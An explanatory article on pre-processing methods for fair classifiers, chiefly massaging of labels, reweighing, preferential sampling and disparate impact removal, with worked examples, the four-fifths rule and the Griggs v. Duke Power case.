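# Massaging labels and disparate impact removal: changing training data to make classifiers fair

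## How a classifier learns discrimination from data, and how it is measured

A computer program that learns to make decisions from past ones tends to repeat any discrimination in them between groups such as men and women. Massaging and disparate impact removal are two methods for reducing this discrimination by altering the records the program learns from. Massaging dates from 2009 and changes some of the recorded outcomes. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes it in full and compares it with related methods. Disparate impact removal comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which takes its standard of fairness from American employment law.

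A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "hire" and "reject". A learning algorithm, rather than a person, produces its rules by finding patterns in past cases, called the training data, that link the facts recorded about each case to its outcome. The recorded outcome is the label, Y, with Y = 1 for the favourable result. The classifier's prediction is Ŷ. The recorded facts may include a protected attribute, A, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions may not lawfully depend. X stands for all the other attributes. The theory mostly assumes two groups, a favoured one (A = 1) and a disadvantaged one (A = 0).

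Kamiran and Calders use a toy data set of ten job applicants:

| Sex | Origin | Highest degree | Job type | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| M | Native | University | Board | Yes |
| M | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | No |
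| F | Native | High school | Education | No |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| F | Native | High school | Board | Yes |

The crude rule "hire the men, reject the women" agrees with seven of the ten records, so a learning algorithm that maximises agreement with the labels will use sex to predict them.

### Two measures of the gap

The share of a group that receives the favourable outcome is its selection rate. Four of the five men were hired and two of the five women, so the selection rates are 80 and 40 percent. The discrimination score, the measure Kamiran and Calders use, is the difference between them:

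discrimination score = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Here that is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. The impact ratio, which Feldman and colleagues use, divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the favoured group's:

impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Here the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean equal selection rates. With Y in place of Ŷ, the same formulas measure the gap in the training data instead of in a classifier's predictions.

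The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions. If a lender approves 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of another, the difference is 15 points and the ratio is a fairly mild 0.83. If a scholarship goes to 4 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, the difference is only 2 points, but the ratio is 0.5. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference partly because it is the numerator of the usual statistical test for comparing two proportions, and they grant that a ratio is equally defensible. Neither measure accounts for qualifications, so a gap does not by itself show that anyone was treated unfairly.

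### Where the bias comes from

Kamiran and Calders describe three situations in which training data carry a gap that a classifier should not reproduce. The simplest is historical discrimination. For example, an employment bureau wants to automate part of the matching of candidates to jobs, and it counts a past match as successful if the company hired the applicant. For senior board positions, companies have systematically favoured white men. The bureau wants to learn which candidate profiles interest companies, but the label also reflects the companies' preference for white men. This is an example of label bias, in which the label Y differs from the fair label Y*, the outcome an unbiased process would have given, in a way that depends on the group.

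Bias can also arise without anyone favouring a group, when different people apply the labels differently. Suppose several researchers survey hospital patients, each covering one region, and have to answer vague questions such as whether a patient is anxious. If the researcher around Eindhoven records anxiety more readily than the others, a classifier will learn to predict it more often for patients there. The "protected" attribute in this case is the patient's region. Treating the gap as an error assumes that the labellers differ more than the patients do. If Eindhoven's patients really are more anxious, removing the gap removes a true finding.

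The third situation is harder because every label may be correct. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a mortgage. Whether a borrower's family would help after a job loss matters a great deal, but the bank cannot observe it. If family help correlates with ethnicity, a classifier that uses ethnicity as a proxy will predict repayment more accurately. Kamiran and Calders quote Turner and Skidmore, who wrote that refusing a minority mortgage applicant on such grounds may be economically rational but is still illegal. Car insurance in Europe is similar. Men have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less.

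A 40-point gap looks the same in a table whichever of these processes produced it, but the cause matters when judging a remedy. Accuracy against the recorded labels is the right goal in the mortgage case, but in the employment bureau's case it partly rewards a classifier for copying the old prejudice. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable in such cases, but they insist on it anyway, arguing that any alternative would require assumptions about which people had been mislabelled. Feldman and colleagues are less concerned about lost accuracy and note that a drop may be the desired result if the accuracy came from past discrimination.

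### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for A before learning often fails to remove discrimination because of proxies, attributes that are not themselves protected but carry information about the protected one. In the table of applicants, job type is a proxy for sex, since everyone who applied for a job in education is a woman. The rule "reject applicants for education jobs, hire everyone else" does not use the sex column, but it agrees with nine of the ten records. It hires all five men and two of the five women, so its discrimination score is 60 points, which is worse than the 40 in the data.

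The general reason is short. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier selects people with attributes x, and 0 otherwise. The selection rate of a group is the sum of f(x) · P(X = x | A) over all values x, so

discrimination score = Σ f(x) · [P(X = x | A = 1) − P(X = x | A = 0)]

The discrimination score can be far from zero even though f does not use A, when X is distributed differently in the two groups. The score is zero for every possible f only if X has the same distribution in both groups.

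Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which excluded people by race without mentioning it. They measured the effect on real data with decision trees, classifiers that make predictions through a series of tests on the attributes. They trained one tree with the protected attribute and one without it, and changed nothing else in the data.

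Census Income, also called Adult, is one of their data sets and recurs throughout this literature. It covers 48,842 people, 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attributes include age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours and capital gains. Sex is the protected attribute. About 30 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women have the favourable label, which gives a discrimination score of 19.45 points and an impact ratio of roughly 0.36. The word discrimination is a convention here, since nobody selected these people for a high income. Another attribute records a person's relationship within the family, with values such as husband and wife, so deleting the sex column removes very little information about the sex of married people.

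The other data sets are German credit, a small set of loan records; Communities and Crimes, with 1,994 American communities labelled by their level of violent crime and split by their share of Black residents; and a Dutch census of 2001, cut down to 60,420 records, in which the label is a prestigious or a low-level occupation and the protected attribute is sex. The decision trees had these discrimination scores:

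| Data set | With the protected attribute | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |

Deleting the attribute did not reduce the discrimination score on Census Income, where the rise of 0.17 points is too small to mean much. It lowered the score by about two points on German credit and on Communities and Crimes. On the Dutch data it cut the score almost in half, presumably because the remaining columns contain less information about sex, but nearly 18 points remained. How much deletion helps depends on the proxies left in the data, and nobody can tell that from the column names alone.

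One can also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders tried this on Census Income, removing the attributes most correlated with sex one by one, and found that discrimination and accuracy typically fell together. Attributes that carry information about sex often carry information about income too.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American courts faced the problem of proxies well before computer scientists did. Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly confined its Black employees to the labour department, where, according to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, the highest-paid worker earned less than the lowest-paid worker in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for the other departments. Black employees later sued over the company's requirement that workers have a diploma or pass intelligence tests. According to the summary in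 U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), neither requirement was meant to measure the ability to learn any particular job.

The Court found for the employees. It held, in the opinion reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The test is business necessity, which means the employer must show that the requirement relates to job performance. The diploma requirement was in effect a proxy for race, and the company's intentions did not decide the case. The ruling is the origin of disparate impact, the legal theory covering neutral-looking practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. Congress wrote it into statute in 1991.

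Disparate treatment, by contrast, covers decisions made because of a person's protected attribute. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman is liable for disparate treatment, while one whose neutral test screens out most women may be liable for disparate impact.

Federal enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule or 80 percent rule, to judge whether a difference in selection rates is large enough to suggest discrimination. Under the guidelines they adopted in 1978, they generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). An impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore a warning sign, and the ratio for the ten applicants is 0.5.

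The guidelines qualify the rule. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, such as ten applicants, and is not statistically significant. A smaller gap may count if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Feldman and colleagues drop these qualifications and define a data set as having disparate impact whenever the ratio is 0.8 or less. Their definition is blunter than the regulation, but they can prove theorems about it. They also point out that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity. The Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026.

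### Where to intervene

Practitioners can reduce the gap before, during or after training. During training, this means changing what the algorithm optimises. Feldman and colleagues cite work by Kamishima and co-authors, who add a penalty for prejudiced outcomes to the quantity the algorithm minimises. The penalty reduces indirect discrimination but also lowers accuracy.

A user can also reduce discrimination after training by changing the classifier's outputs. Many classifiers produce a score for each person, and the user can set a lower cut-off for women than for men so that the selection rates match. Kamiran and Calders tested separate cut-offs on Census Income and found that they reduced accuracy much less than flipping the classifier's decisions at random within each group. They kept separate cut-offs as a benchmark for other methods to approach but rejected them for practical use. The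 method requires A at the moment of decision, and they thought it contradictory to use the protected attribute explicitly to make decisions independent of it. It could also expose the user to legal liability.

Changing the data before training a classifier is called pre-processing. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then run on the altered data, and in the methods of Kamiran and Calders the finished classifier does not need anyone's sex or race as an input. The weak point is that discrimination-free data does not guarantee a discrimination-free classifier. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a classifier trained on such data is likely to discriminate less, and they rely on experiments to support this. Feldman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that an outsider could check from the data without seeing the decision-making algorithm, which a company may wish to keep secret.

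Massaging changes the labels Y of a few selected people in each group and leaves the other attributes X unchanged. The repair in disparate impact removal changes X so that its distribution is the same in every group, and leaves all the labels unchanged. Neither method changes A.

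## Massaging: which labels are changed, and how many

Kamiran and Calders introduced massaging in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009) and tested it on records of credit applications. They wanted to remove bias from a data set with the least intrusive changes. Massaging gives the favourable label to some people in the disadvantaged group who lack it and takes it from the same number of people in the favoured group who have it, until the two groups' selection rates in the training data match. The 2009 version used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats attributes as independent, both to choose these people and to learn from the altered data. The 2011 paper allows any combination of models for these two steps. Massaging is still a standard point of comparison, for example in the experiments of *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025).

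### The procedure

Massaging needs a ranker, a model that scores people by how likely they are to have the favourable label. Most classifiers can serve as one. The steps are:

1. Train a ranker on the original data and score everyone with it.
2. List the disadvantaged people who have the unfavourable label, from the highest score down. These are the candidates for promotion.
3. List the favoured people who have the favourable label, from the lowest score up. These are the candidates for demotion.
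4. Calculate M, the number of swaps that brings the discrimination score of the labels to zero.
5. Switch the labels of the first M people on each list.
6. Train any classifier on the altered data.

Everyone else keeps their label. Demoting a disadvantaged person or promoting a favoured one would only widen the gap.

### The formula for M

Suppose the disadvantaged group has n₀ people, p₀ of them with the favourable label, and the favoured group has n₁ people, p₁ of them with the favourable label. Let n = n₀ + n₁, and let d be the discrimination score of the labels, p₁/n₁ − p₀/n₀. After M swaps the score is

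(p₁ − M)/n₁ − (p₀ + M)/n₀ = d − M · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) = d − M · n/(n₀n₁)

and it reaches zero when

M = d · n₀n₁/n

Each swap creates one favourable label and removes another, so the total stays at p₀ + p₁. Both groups therefore end at the overall rate, (p₀ + p₁)/n, and M is the number of favourable labels the disadvantaged group needs to reach that rate. The favoured group starts with M more than it would have at that rate, so each list has at least M entries.

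The number of changes depends on the group sizes as well as the gap. With two groups of equal size, removing a gap of 20 percentage points means changing 10 percent of all labels. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 5 percent of the data, removing the same gap means changing 1.9 percent of all labels, because each promotion raises a small group's rate by more.

M is often not a whole number. Kamiran and Calders round it up, which they say leaves a slight gap in the other direction. In small data sets that gap can be large. The textbook chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* works through an example with six citizens, five of whom have the favourable label, and four non-citizens, one of whom has it. The formula gives M = 1.4, and rounding up to 2 leaves the citizens at 3 of 6 and the non-citizens at 3 of 4. This turns a 58-point gap in favour of citizens into a 25-point gap against them.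 Rounding down would have left a smaller gap of about 17 points in the original direction.

### The ten applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with the ten job applicants, using naive Bayes as the ranker. Three women were rejected and four men were hired, so the lists are short:

| List | Origin | Highest degree | Job type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (women) | Native | High school | Education | 40% |
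| Promotion (women) | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
| Promotion (women) | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
| Demotion (men) | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | 69% |
| Demotion (men) | Native | University | Board | 89% |
| Demotion (men) | Native | High school | Board | 98% |
| Demotion (men) | Native | High school | Board | 98% |

The discrimination score is 0.4 and each group has five people, so M = 0.4 × 5 × 5/10 = 1. Massaging changes the label of the woman with a score of 40 percent to "hired" and the label of the man with a score of 69 percent to "rejected". Three of the five men and three of the five women now have the favourable label, and the total number of favourable labels is still six.

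At first sight the swap looks unfair to the man, whose score was much higher. But the ranker uses the sex column. It gives a native man with a high-school diploma who applied for a board job 98 percent, and a woman with the same record 93 percent. In this small data set, being male multiplies the odds of the favourable label by 10/3. The promoted woman's odds are about 0.67 to 1, and 0.67 × 10/3 is 2.23, which corresponds to a probability of 69 percent. If she were a man, she would have exactly the score of the man who loses his label to her. (The sex column has no effect on the order within each list, because naive Bayes applies the same factor to everyone of the same sex. Other rankers need not behave this way.)

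The swap closes the gap between men and women but widens the gap by origin, because the promoted woman is native and the demoted man is not. Before the swap, employers had hired five of the six native applicants and one of the four others. Afterwards all six native applicants have the favourable label and none of the others do. The gap by origin has grown from 58 points to 100, and the rule "hire natives, reject everyone else" now fits the data perfectly. We cannot tell from ten invented records how often this happens, but the mechanism is general, because the ranker learns from the recorded labels and so picks up any other preferences in them. Kamiran and Calders limit their method to one protected attribute with two values and leave combinations such as sex and ethnicity, which they call a harder problem, to future work.

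### Census Income

On Census Income, with 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a discrimination score of 19.45 points, the formula gives

M = 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842 ≈ 2,105.3

which rounds up to 2,106. Massaging therefore changes 4,212 labels, or 8.6 percent of the total. Rounding is harmless at this scale, since a single swap moves the score by less than a hundredth of a point.

Massaging changes 8.6 percent of the labels overall, but a much larger share among people with favourable labels. The number of women with the favourable label rises from about 1,800 to about 3,900, so more than half of the women labelled as high earners after massaging actually earned $50,000 or less. About a fifth of the high-earning men lose their label. One can regard new labels for past hiring decisions as corrections, but income is a fact about a person, so the new labels here are false. Kamiran and Calders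 concede that massaging is rather intrusive, and they developed other methods that leave the labels unchanged.

M is nevertheless the smallest number of swaps that removes the gap while keeping the total number of positive labels fixed. Kamiran and Calders contrast this approach with a method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, which compares each person with similar people in both groups and relabels until all the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think data cleaned this way would probably be more desirable legally, because fewer cases of unequal treatment would remain. They doubt only whether it would suit training a discrimination-free classifier.

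### Why the method starts near the border

Changing the labels of any M people from each list would bring the gap to zero. To lose as little accuracy as possible, Kamiran and Calders use the ranker to choose the people closest to the decision border, the score at which a classifier switches from no to yes. If a woman has a score of 2 percent, almost everyone with a record like hers has the unfavourable label, so promoting her would train the classifier to misjudge people like her. People with records like that of a woman at 48 percent are split almost evenly between the two labels, and *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes promoting her as giving her the benefit of the doubt.

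The promotion list can start far from the border. A rejected woman with a score of 95 percent comes before one with 48 percent, and promoting her makes the labels fit the general pattern better, because her high score means that she resembles people with the favourable label. In a large data set, the list runs from people whose labels look like mistakes, through doubtful cases, to people whose rejection matches the ranker's prediction. M determines how far down the list the swaps go. On Census Income, they change the labels of about 15 percent of the women with the unfavourable label. In the textbook example with four non-citizens, they reach a person with a score of 9 percent, because only three candidates are on the list.

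Kamiran and Calders give another reason for concentrating on the border when they present a related method that duplicates and removes records. They suggest that people close to the border are the most likely to have suffered or gained from discrimination. This is plausible where a prejudiced employer may still hire an outstanding woman and reject a hopeless man, so that prejudice decides only the close cases. But an employer who refuses to consider women for board positions rejects outstanding women too. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Kamiran and Calders' defence of accuracy as the goal, where they refuse to assume anything about who was mislabelled.

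In *The Price of Diversity*, Bandi and Bertsimas (2021) fix the share of labels to flip in each group. An optimisation program then chooses the labels and the classifier's parameters together, without a separate ranker, so that the classifier fits the altered labels as closely as possible. They also limit how much the average grades or test scores of the people with favourable labels can change. Massaging has no such limit and relies on the ranker's scores to keep the promoted people comparable with those already selected.

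### Three assumptions

Kamiran and Calders state three assumptions, which they call strong. One is that the aim is the most accurate classifier with a discrimination score of zero, where accuracy means agreement with the recorded labels. They massage only the training data and measure accuracy on unaltered records. On Census Income, a classifier that reproduced the massaged labels exactly would be only 91.4 percent accurate, because its labels would differ from the recorded ones on the 8.6 percent of records that massaging had changed.

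They also assume that the finished classifier should not use the protected attribute A, which is why separate cut-offs were ruled out. Massaging meets this requirement by using A only to change the training data.

The remaining assumption is that the classifier's share of favourable predictions should roughly match the share of favourable labels in the data. This makes sense when the favourable outcome is scarce, as when a bank can grant only so many loans or a university has a fixed number of places. The assumption also rules out the trivial solution of predicting a low income for everyone in Census Income, which has a discrimination score of zero and is right about 76 percent of the time.

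*On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) argues more generally that changing the acceptance rate changes both the accuracy and the discrimination score to expect, so classifiers with different rates are not comparable. The acceptance rate also limits how high the score can be. If a classifier accepts 24 percent of people and 67 percent of the population are men, the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is largest when everyone accepted is a man, at 0.24/0.67, or 36 points. At an acceptance rate of 10 percent, the largest possible gap is 15 points. A lender could therefore lower its score by refusing more applicants of both sexes, without treating women any better relative to men.

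### How much accuracy a smaller gap costs

Kamiran and Calders also calculated the minimum loss of accuracy needed to remove a given amount of discrimination. They start from a perfect classifier, which reproduces every recorded label and therefore all the discrimination in the labels. Only two kinds of error reduce its discrimination score. Accepting a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable label lowers the score by 1/n₀, and rejecting a favoured person with a favourable label lowers it by 1/n₁. Either error lowers accuracy by 1/n.

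Let R be the amount of discrimination to remove. If the overall share of favourable predictions has to stay the same, every extra acceptance needs an extra rejection, and the calculation is the one for M with R in place of d. The classifier must make R · n₀n₁/n errors of each kind, so

accuracy lost = 2 · (n₀/n) · (n₁/n) · R

If the share may change, the cheapest course is to make all the errors in the smaller group, where each one moves the selection rate further. That takes R errors for each member of the smaller group, so

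accuracy lost = (share of the smaller group) · R

Both relationships are linear, so each further point of discrimination removed lowers accuracy by the same amount. On Census Income, removing all 19.45 points lowers accuracy by 8.6 points if the share of favourable predictions stays fixed, and massaging likewise changes 8.6 percent of the labels. The classifier then misclassifies 13 percent of women and 6.45 percent of men. If the share may rise, accuracy falls by only 6.4 points. The classifier accepts about 3,150 additional women and rejects no additional men, which raises the share of favourable predictions from 24 to 30 percent.

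Those two error rates add up to the original gap, which is the smallest total possible for a classifier that selects the same share of both groups. Such a classifier's error rate in each group is at least the distance between that share and the group's rate of favourable labels, and the two distances together cannot be smaller than the gap. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) contains a general theorem of this kind, which shows that no algorithm with equal selection rates can have a small combined error when the rates of favourable labels differ between groups.

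The theorem allows a real classifier to reach a zero gap without becoming less accurate. The line starts at 100 percent accuracy, and on Census Income it reaches a zero gap at about 93.5 percent if the share of favourable predictions may change. A decision tree trained on the original data is only about 86 percent accurate. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) draw the same conclusion for American discrimination law, where a plaintiff can win by showing that an equally effective and less discriminatory practice was available. They measure performance by weighing correct acceptances against wrongful ones, and they prove that an equally good alternative with a zero gap exists unless the original classifier performs above a certain threshold. They argue that this threshold is so high in practice that a company could hardly use the trade-off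 as a defence. But the alternative may depend on knowing everyone's true label, and they warn that a reasonable model of this kind is not always available or easy to find.

### Why a ranker does better than the straight line

Kamiran and Calders extend the theorem to imperfect classifiers whose predictions are changed at random within each group to reduce the gap. If a classifier has accuracy a, changing a randomly chosen prediction loses a correct answer with probability a and gains one with probability 1 − a, so the average loss per change is 2a − 1. Accuracy therefore again falls linearly as the gap shrinks, by 2a − 1 times as much as for a perfect classifier. The decision tree on Census Income has a = 0.86 and a discrimination score of 16.48, so removing the whole gap at random, with the share of favourable predictions fixed, would lower its accuracy by about 5.3 points.

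Scores allow a more careful choice of which predictions to change. Changing the prediction for someone whose probability of the favourable label is 0.55 loses 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 0.10, of a correct answer on average, while for someone at 0.95 the loss is 0.90. Random changes lose the average of these amounts over everybody. A ranker can begin with the doubtful cases and move on to the others only as the remaining gap requires, so the loss starts near zero and rises with each further point of the gap closed. Kamiran and Calders did not prove this, but their comparison of separate cut-offs with random changes on Census Income supports it for a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes.

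Later work supplied the theory. As Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, set out, the most accurate classifier under a limit on the gap selects people whose probability of the favourable label exceeds a cut-off that depends on their group:

favoured group: 1/2 + λ/(2 · n₁/n)

disadvantaged group: 1/2 − λ/(2 · n₀/n)

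λ is zero when there is no limit on the gap and grows as the permitted gap shrinks. With the group sizes of Census Income, a λ of 0.1 puts the cut-off at about 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women. The women's cut-off moves twice as far because there are half as many women, so each additional woman selected closes more of the gap and justifies a larger loss of accuracy. These cut-offs change the overall share of favourable predictions, which Kamiran and Calders' third assumption would hold fixed.

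The optimal classifier also needs each person's group, A, as an input. Massaged labels reflect different standards for men and women, but a classifier trained on them without A must give the same prediction to a man and a woman with identical attributes. It can equalise the selection rates only by favouring attributes that are more common among women, so how far it narrows the gap depends on the proxies for A in X.

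Zeng, Ward and Cheng (2024), in *FairRR*, show exactly how altered labels correspond to separate cut-offs, for a classifier that does use A. They switch labels in the same two directions as massaging, but at random, with calculated probabilities and without a ranker. Suppose they turn a fifth of the men's favourable labels into unfavourable ones. A man whose original probability was η now has a probability of 0.8η, which exceeds one half only if η exceeds 0.625. If they also turn a fifth of the women's unfavourable labels into favourable ones, a woman's probability becomes η + 0.2(1 − η), which exceeds one half if η exceeds 0.375. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels, with the usual cut-off of one half, behaves like one with cut-offs of 0.625 for men and 0.375 for women on the original data. If the two groups are the same size, these are optimal cut-offs of the kind Sharma and colleagues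 describe.

Random changes to training labels do much less harm than random changes to predictions, because changed labels average out over the many people with similar records, while a changed prediction is a final decision about one person. This averaging needs plenty of data. The right probabilities for changing labels also depend on the gap in the finished classifier, so Zeng and colleagues have to train it repeatedly to find them. Massaging needs only the ranker, one calculation of M and one round of training, but its formula sets only the gap in the labels to zero, and the gap in the predictions depends on the learning algorithm.

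## Other ways to rebalance the data, and what classifiers learn from them

Besides massaging, Kamiran and Calders developed methods that keep every label and change how much each record counts in training. Like massaging, these methods remove the gap from the training data, but how much of the correction carries over to predictions varies considerably between learning algorithms.

### Reweighing

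Reweighing gives each person a weight that depends only on their group and their label:

weight = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually have it. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1. For the ten job applicants, half of whom are women and 60 percent of whom got the job, the weights are:

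| Group and label | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |

Each sex has a total weight of 5, of which 3 belongs to people with the favourable label, so the discrimination score of the weighted data is zero. The overall rate of favourable labels is still 60 percent.

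Algorithms that work by counting, such as naive Bayes and decision trees, can add up people's weights instead of counting people. Misclassifying a hired woman then counts as much as misclassifying 2.25 rejected women, which pushes the classifier towards accepting women. If the classifier uses the sex column and estimates probabilities well, the effect is again the same as using separate cut-offs for women and men. A woman whose original probability of the favourable label is η gets a favourable prediction when 1.5η exceeds 0.67(1 − η), that is, when η exceeds 0.31. For a man, η has to exceed 0.73. On Census Income, where the gap is smaller, the same calculation gives cut-offs of about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men.

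Reweighing needs no ranker and gives the same weight to everyone with the same group and label. It can still change the gaps between other groups. Among the ten applicants, weighting widens the gap between native and non-native applicants from 58 points to 70, mainly because the one rejected man, who now counts double, is non-native. Massaging widened that gap to 100 points.

### Duplicating and removing records

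Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and leave out others. Their example has 40 people, 20 in each group. The disadvantaged group has 8 favourable labels and the favoured group has 12. If group and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 10 people, so two combinations have two records too few and the other two have two too many.

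Uniform sampling draws the required number of records at random from each combination, so that everyone in it has the same chance of appearing twice or dropping out. Preferential sampling uses a ranker to choose the people closest to the decision border. In the example it makes these changes:

- It removes the two rejected disadvantaged people with the highest scores and duplicates the two accepted ones with the lowest scores.
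- It removes the two accepted favoured people with the lowest scores and duplicates the two rejected ones with the highest scores.

Preferential sampling adds or removes M records in each combination, the same M that massaging uses. Massaging would correct this data set with two swaps, which change four labels, while preferential sampling removes four records and duplicates four.

The preference for the border weakens when a combination is very rare. Census Income has about 1,770 women with the favourable label, and the method needs about 3,875. It therefore includes all of them twice and uses the ranker only to pick the roughly one-fifth who appear a third time. No label is false, but the classifier learns to recognise high-earning women from a small number of people, each counted two or three times.

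### Which differences should go

All these methods aim for equal selection rates in the training data, regardless of why the rates differed. Methods from two other lines of work first check whether the people in the two groups were comparable, and use the result to determine what to change.

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) compare each person with their nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar attributes. Suppose an employer rejected a woman, hired four of the five men most similar to her, and hired only one of the five most similar women. The difference suggests that the employer treated people like her differently because of their sex, so the method changes her label. Kamiran and Calders describe this as very close to massaging with a nearest-neighbour ranker. But the relabelling stops when the labels are consistent, and the selection rates may still differ at that point because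 the method compares only similar people.

The result depends on how similarity is defined. If job type counts heavily, a woman who applied for a job in education has few male neighbours, and the comparison misses any bias in how employers treat such jobs. Kamiran and Calders suggest giving more weight to attributes that are legitimate grounds for a decision, such as a driver's number of past accidents. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) adds causal reasoning to the method. It compares a woman's neighbours with those of the man she would have been, with her other attributes adjusted for the effect of sex.

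Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), take a legitimate attribute as given and remove only the part of the gap that it does not explain. Their example is a fictitious university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine is harder to get into than computer science, and most women apply for medicine:

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
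|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Accepted under equal treatment | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The university accepts 41 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women, a gap of 22 points. Under equal treatment within each programme, it would accept 36 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are what they call bad discrimination. If E is the explanatory attribute, here the programme, the formula is

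explained gap = Σ [P(E = e | A = 1) − P(E = e | A = 0)] · P*(e)

where the sum runs over all values e, and P*(e) is the selection rate that both groups should have had at that value.

P*(e) cannot be observed, so estimating it requires an assumption about the bias. The assumption here is that the university scores applicants objectively, then adds a fixed bonus to men's scores and subtracts the same amount from women's. If men and women within a programme are equally able, the share of men who get in because of the bias is about equal to the share of women who are kept out by it, and P*(e) is the simple average of the two acceptance rates. In medicine, where those rates are 15 and 25 percent, P*(e) is 20 percent. Under this model, it would be wrong to use the programme's actual acceptance rate, which is only 17 percent in medicine because most applicants there are women and the bias lowered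 their scores. Using the actual rates would raise the explained gap from 12 points to 15.6 and so count part of the discrimination as explained.

Overall acceptance rates can even suggest bias against the wrong sex. If men and women swapped their preferences but each programme kept its acceptance rates for each sex, the university would accept 31 percent of the women and 29 percent of the men. Women would seem slightly favoured while being 10 points behind in each programme. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The opposite error arose at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44 percent of male graduate applicants and 35 percent of female ones. Within departments there was a small bias in favour of women, but they had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

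To remove only the unexplained part, Žliobaitė and colleagues split the data by the explanatory attribute and massage each part separately, moving both groups to the rate P*(e). They call this local massaging and adapt preferential sampling in the same way. In the university example, local massaging promotes 50 women and demotes 50 men. Ordinary massaging would make 110 swaps and bring both sexes to 30 percent by favouring women over men within the programmes.

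They tested this on 15,696 records from Census Income, treating each of the other attributes in turn as the explanation for the gap between men and women. With marital status as the explanation, ordinary massaging overcorrected and produced a gap in favour of women. Local massaging and local preferential sampling brought the unexplained gap close to zero for nearly every attribute, and accuracy fell by at most 5 percent. The local methods worked less well on the Dutch census, where few attributes correlate strongly with sex.

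The calculation cannot determine which attributes are legitimate. The family relationship attribute explains much of the gap on Census Income, but it also reveals the sex of married people. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. They also assume that the explanatory attribute contains no hidden discrimination. That assumption fails for Duke Power's diploma requirement. Having a diploma would have explained much of the gap between Black and white employees, yet the Court ruled against the company.

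Recent causal methods extend the same idea to many attributes. In *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025), the user sorts the attributes into those that may legitimately affect the decision, even if sex or race influences them, and those that may not. The method then generates new training records that keep the relationships among the attributes as close as possible to the original ones, but draws each label from a distribution that depends only on the permitted attributes. If physical strength is a permitted ground for hiring manual workers, the new data still contain strong women and weak men, and strong women have the same chance of a job as equally strong men. Earlier approaches often needed a diagram of which attributes cause which, but *CausalPre* does not.

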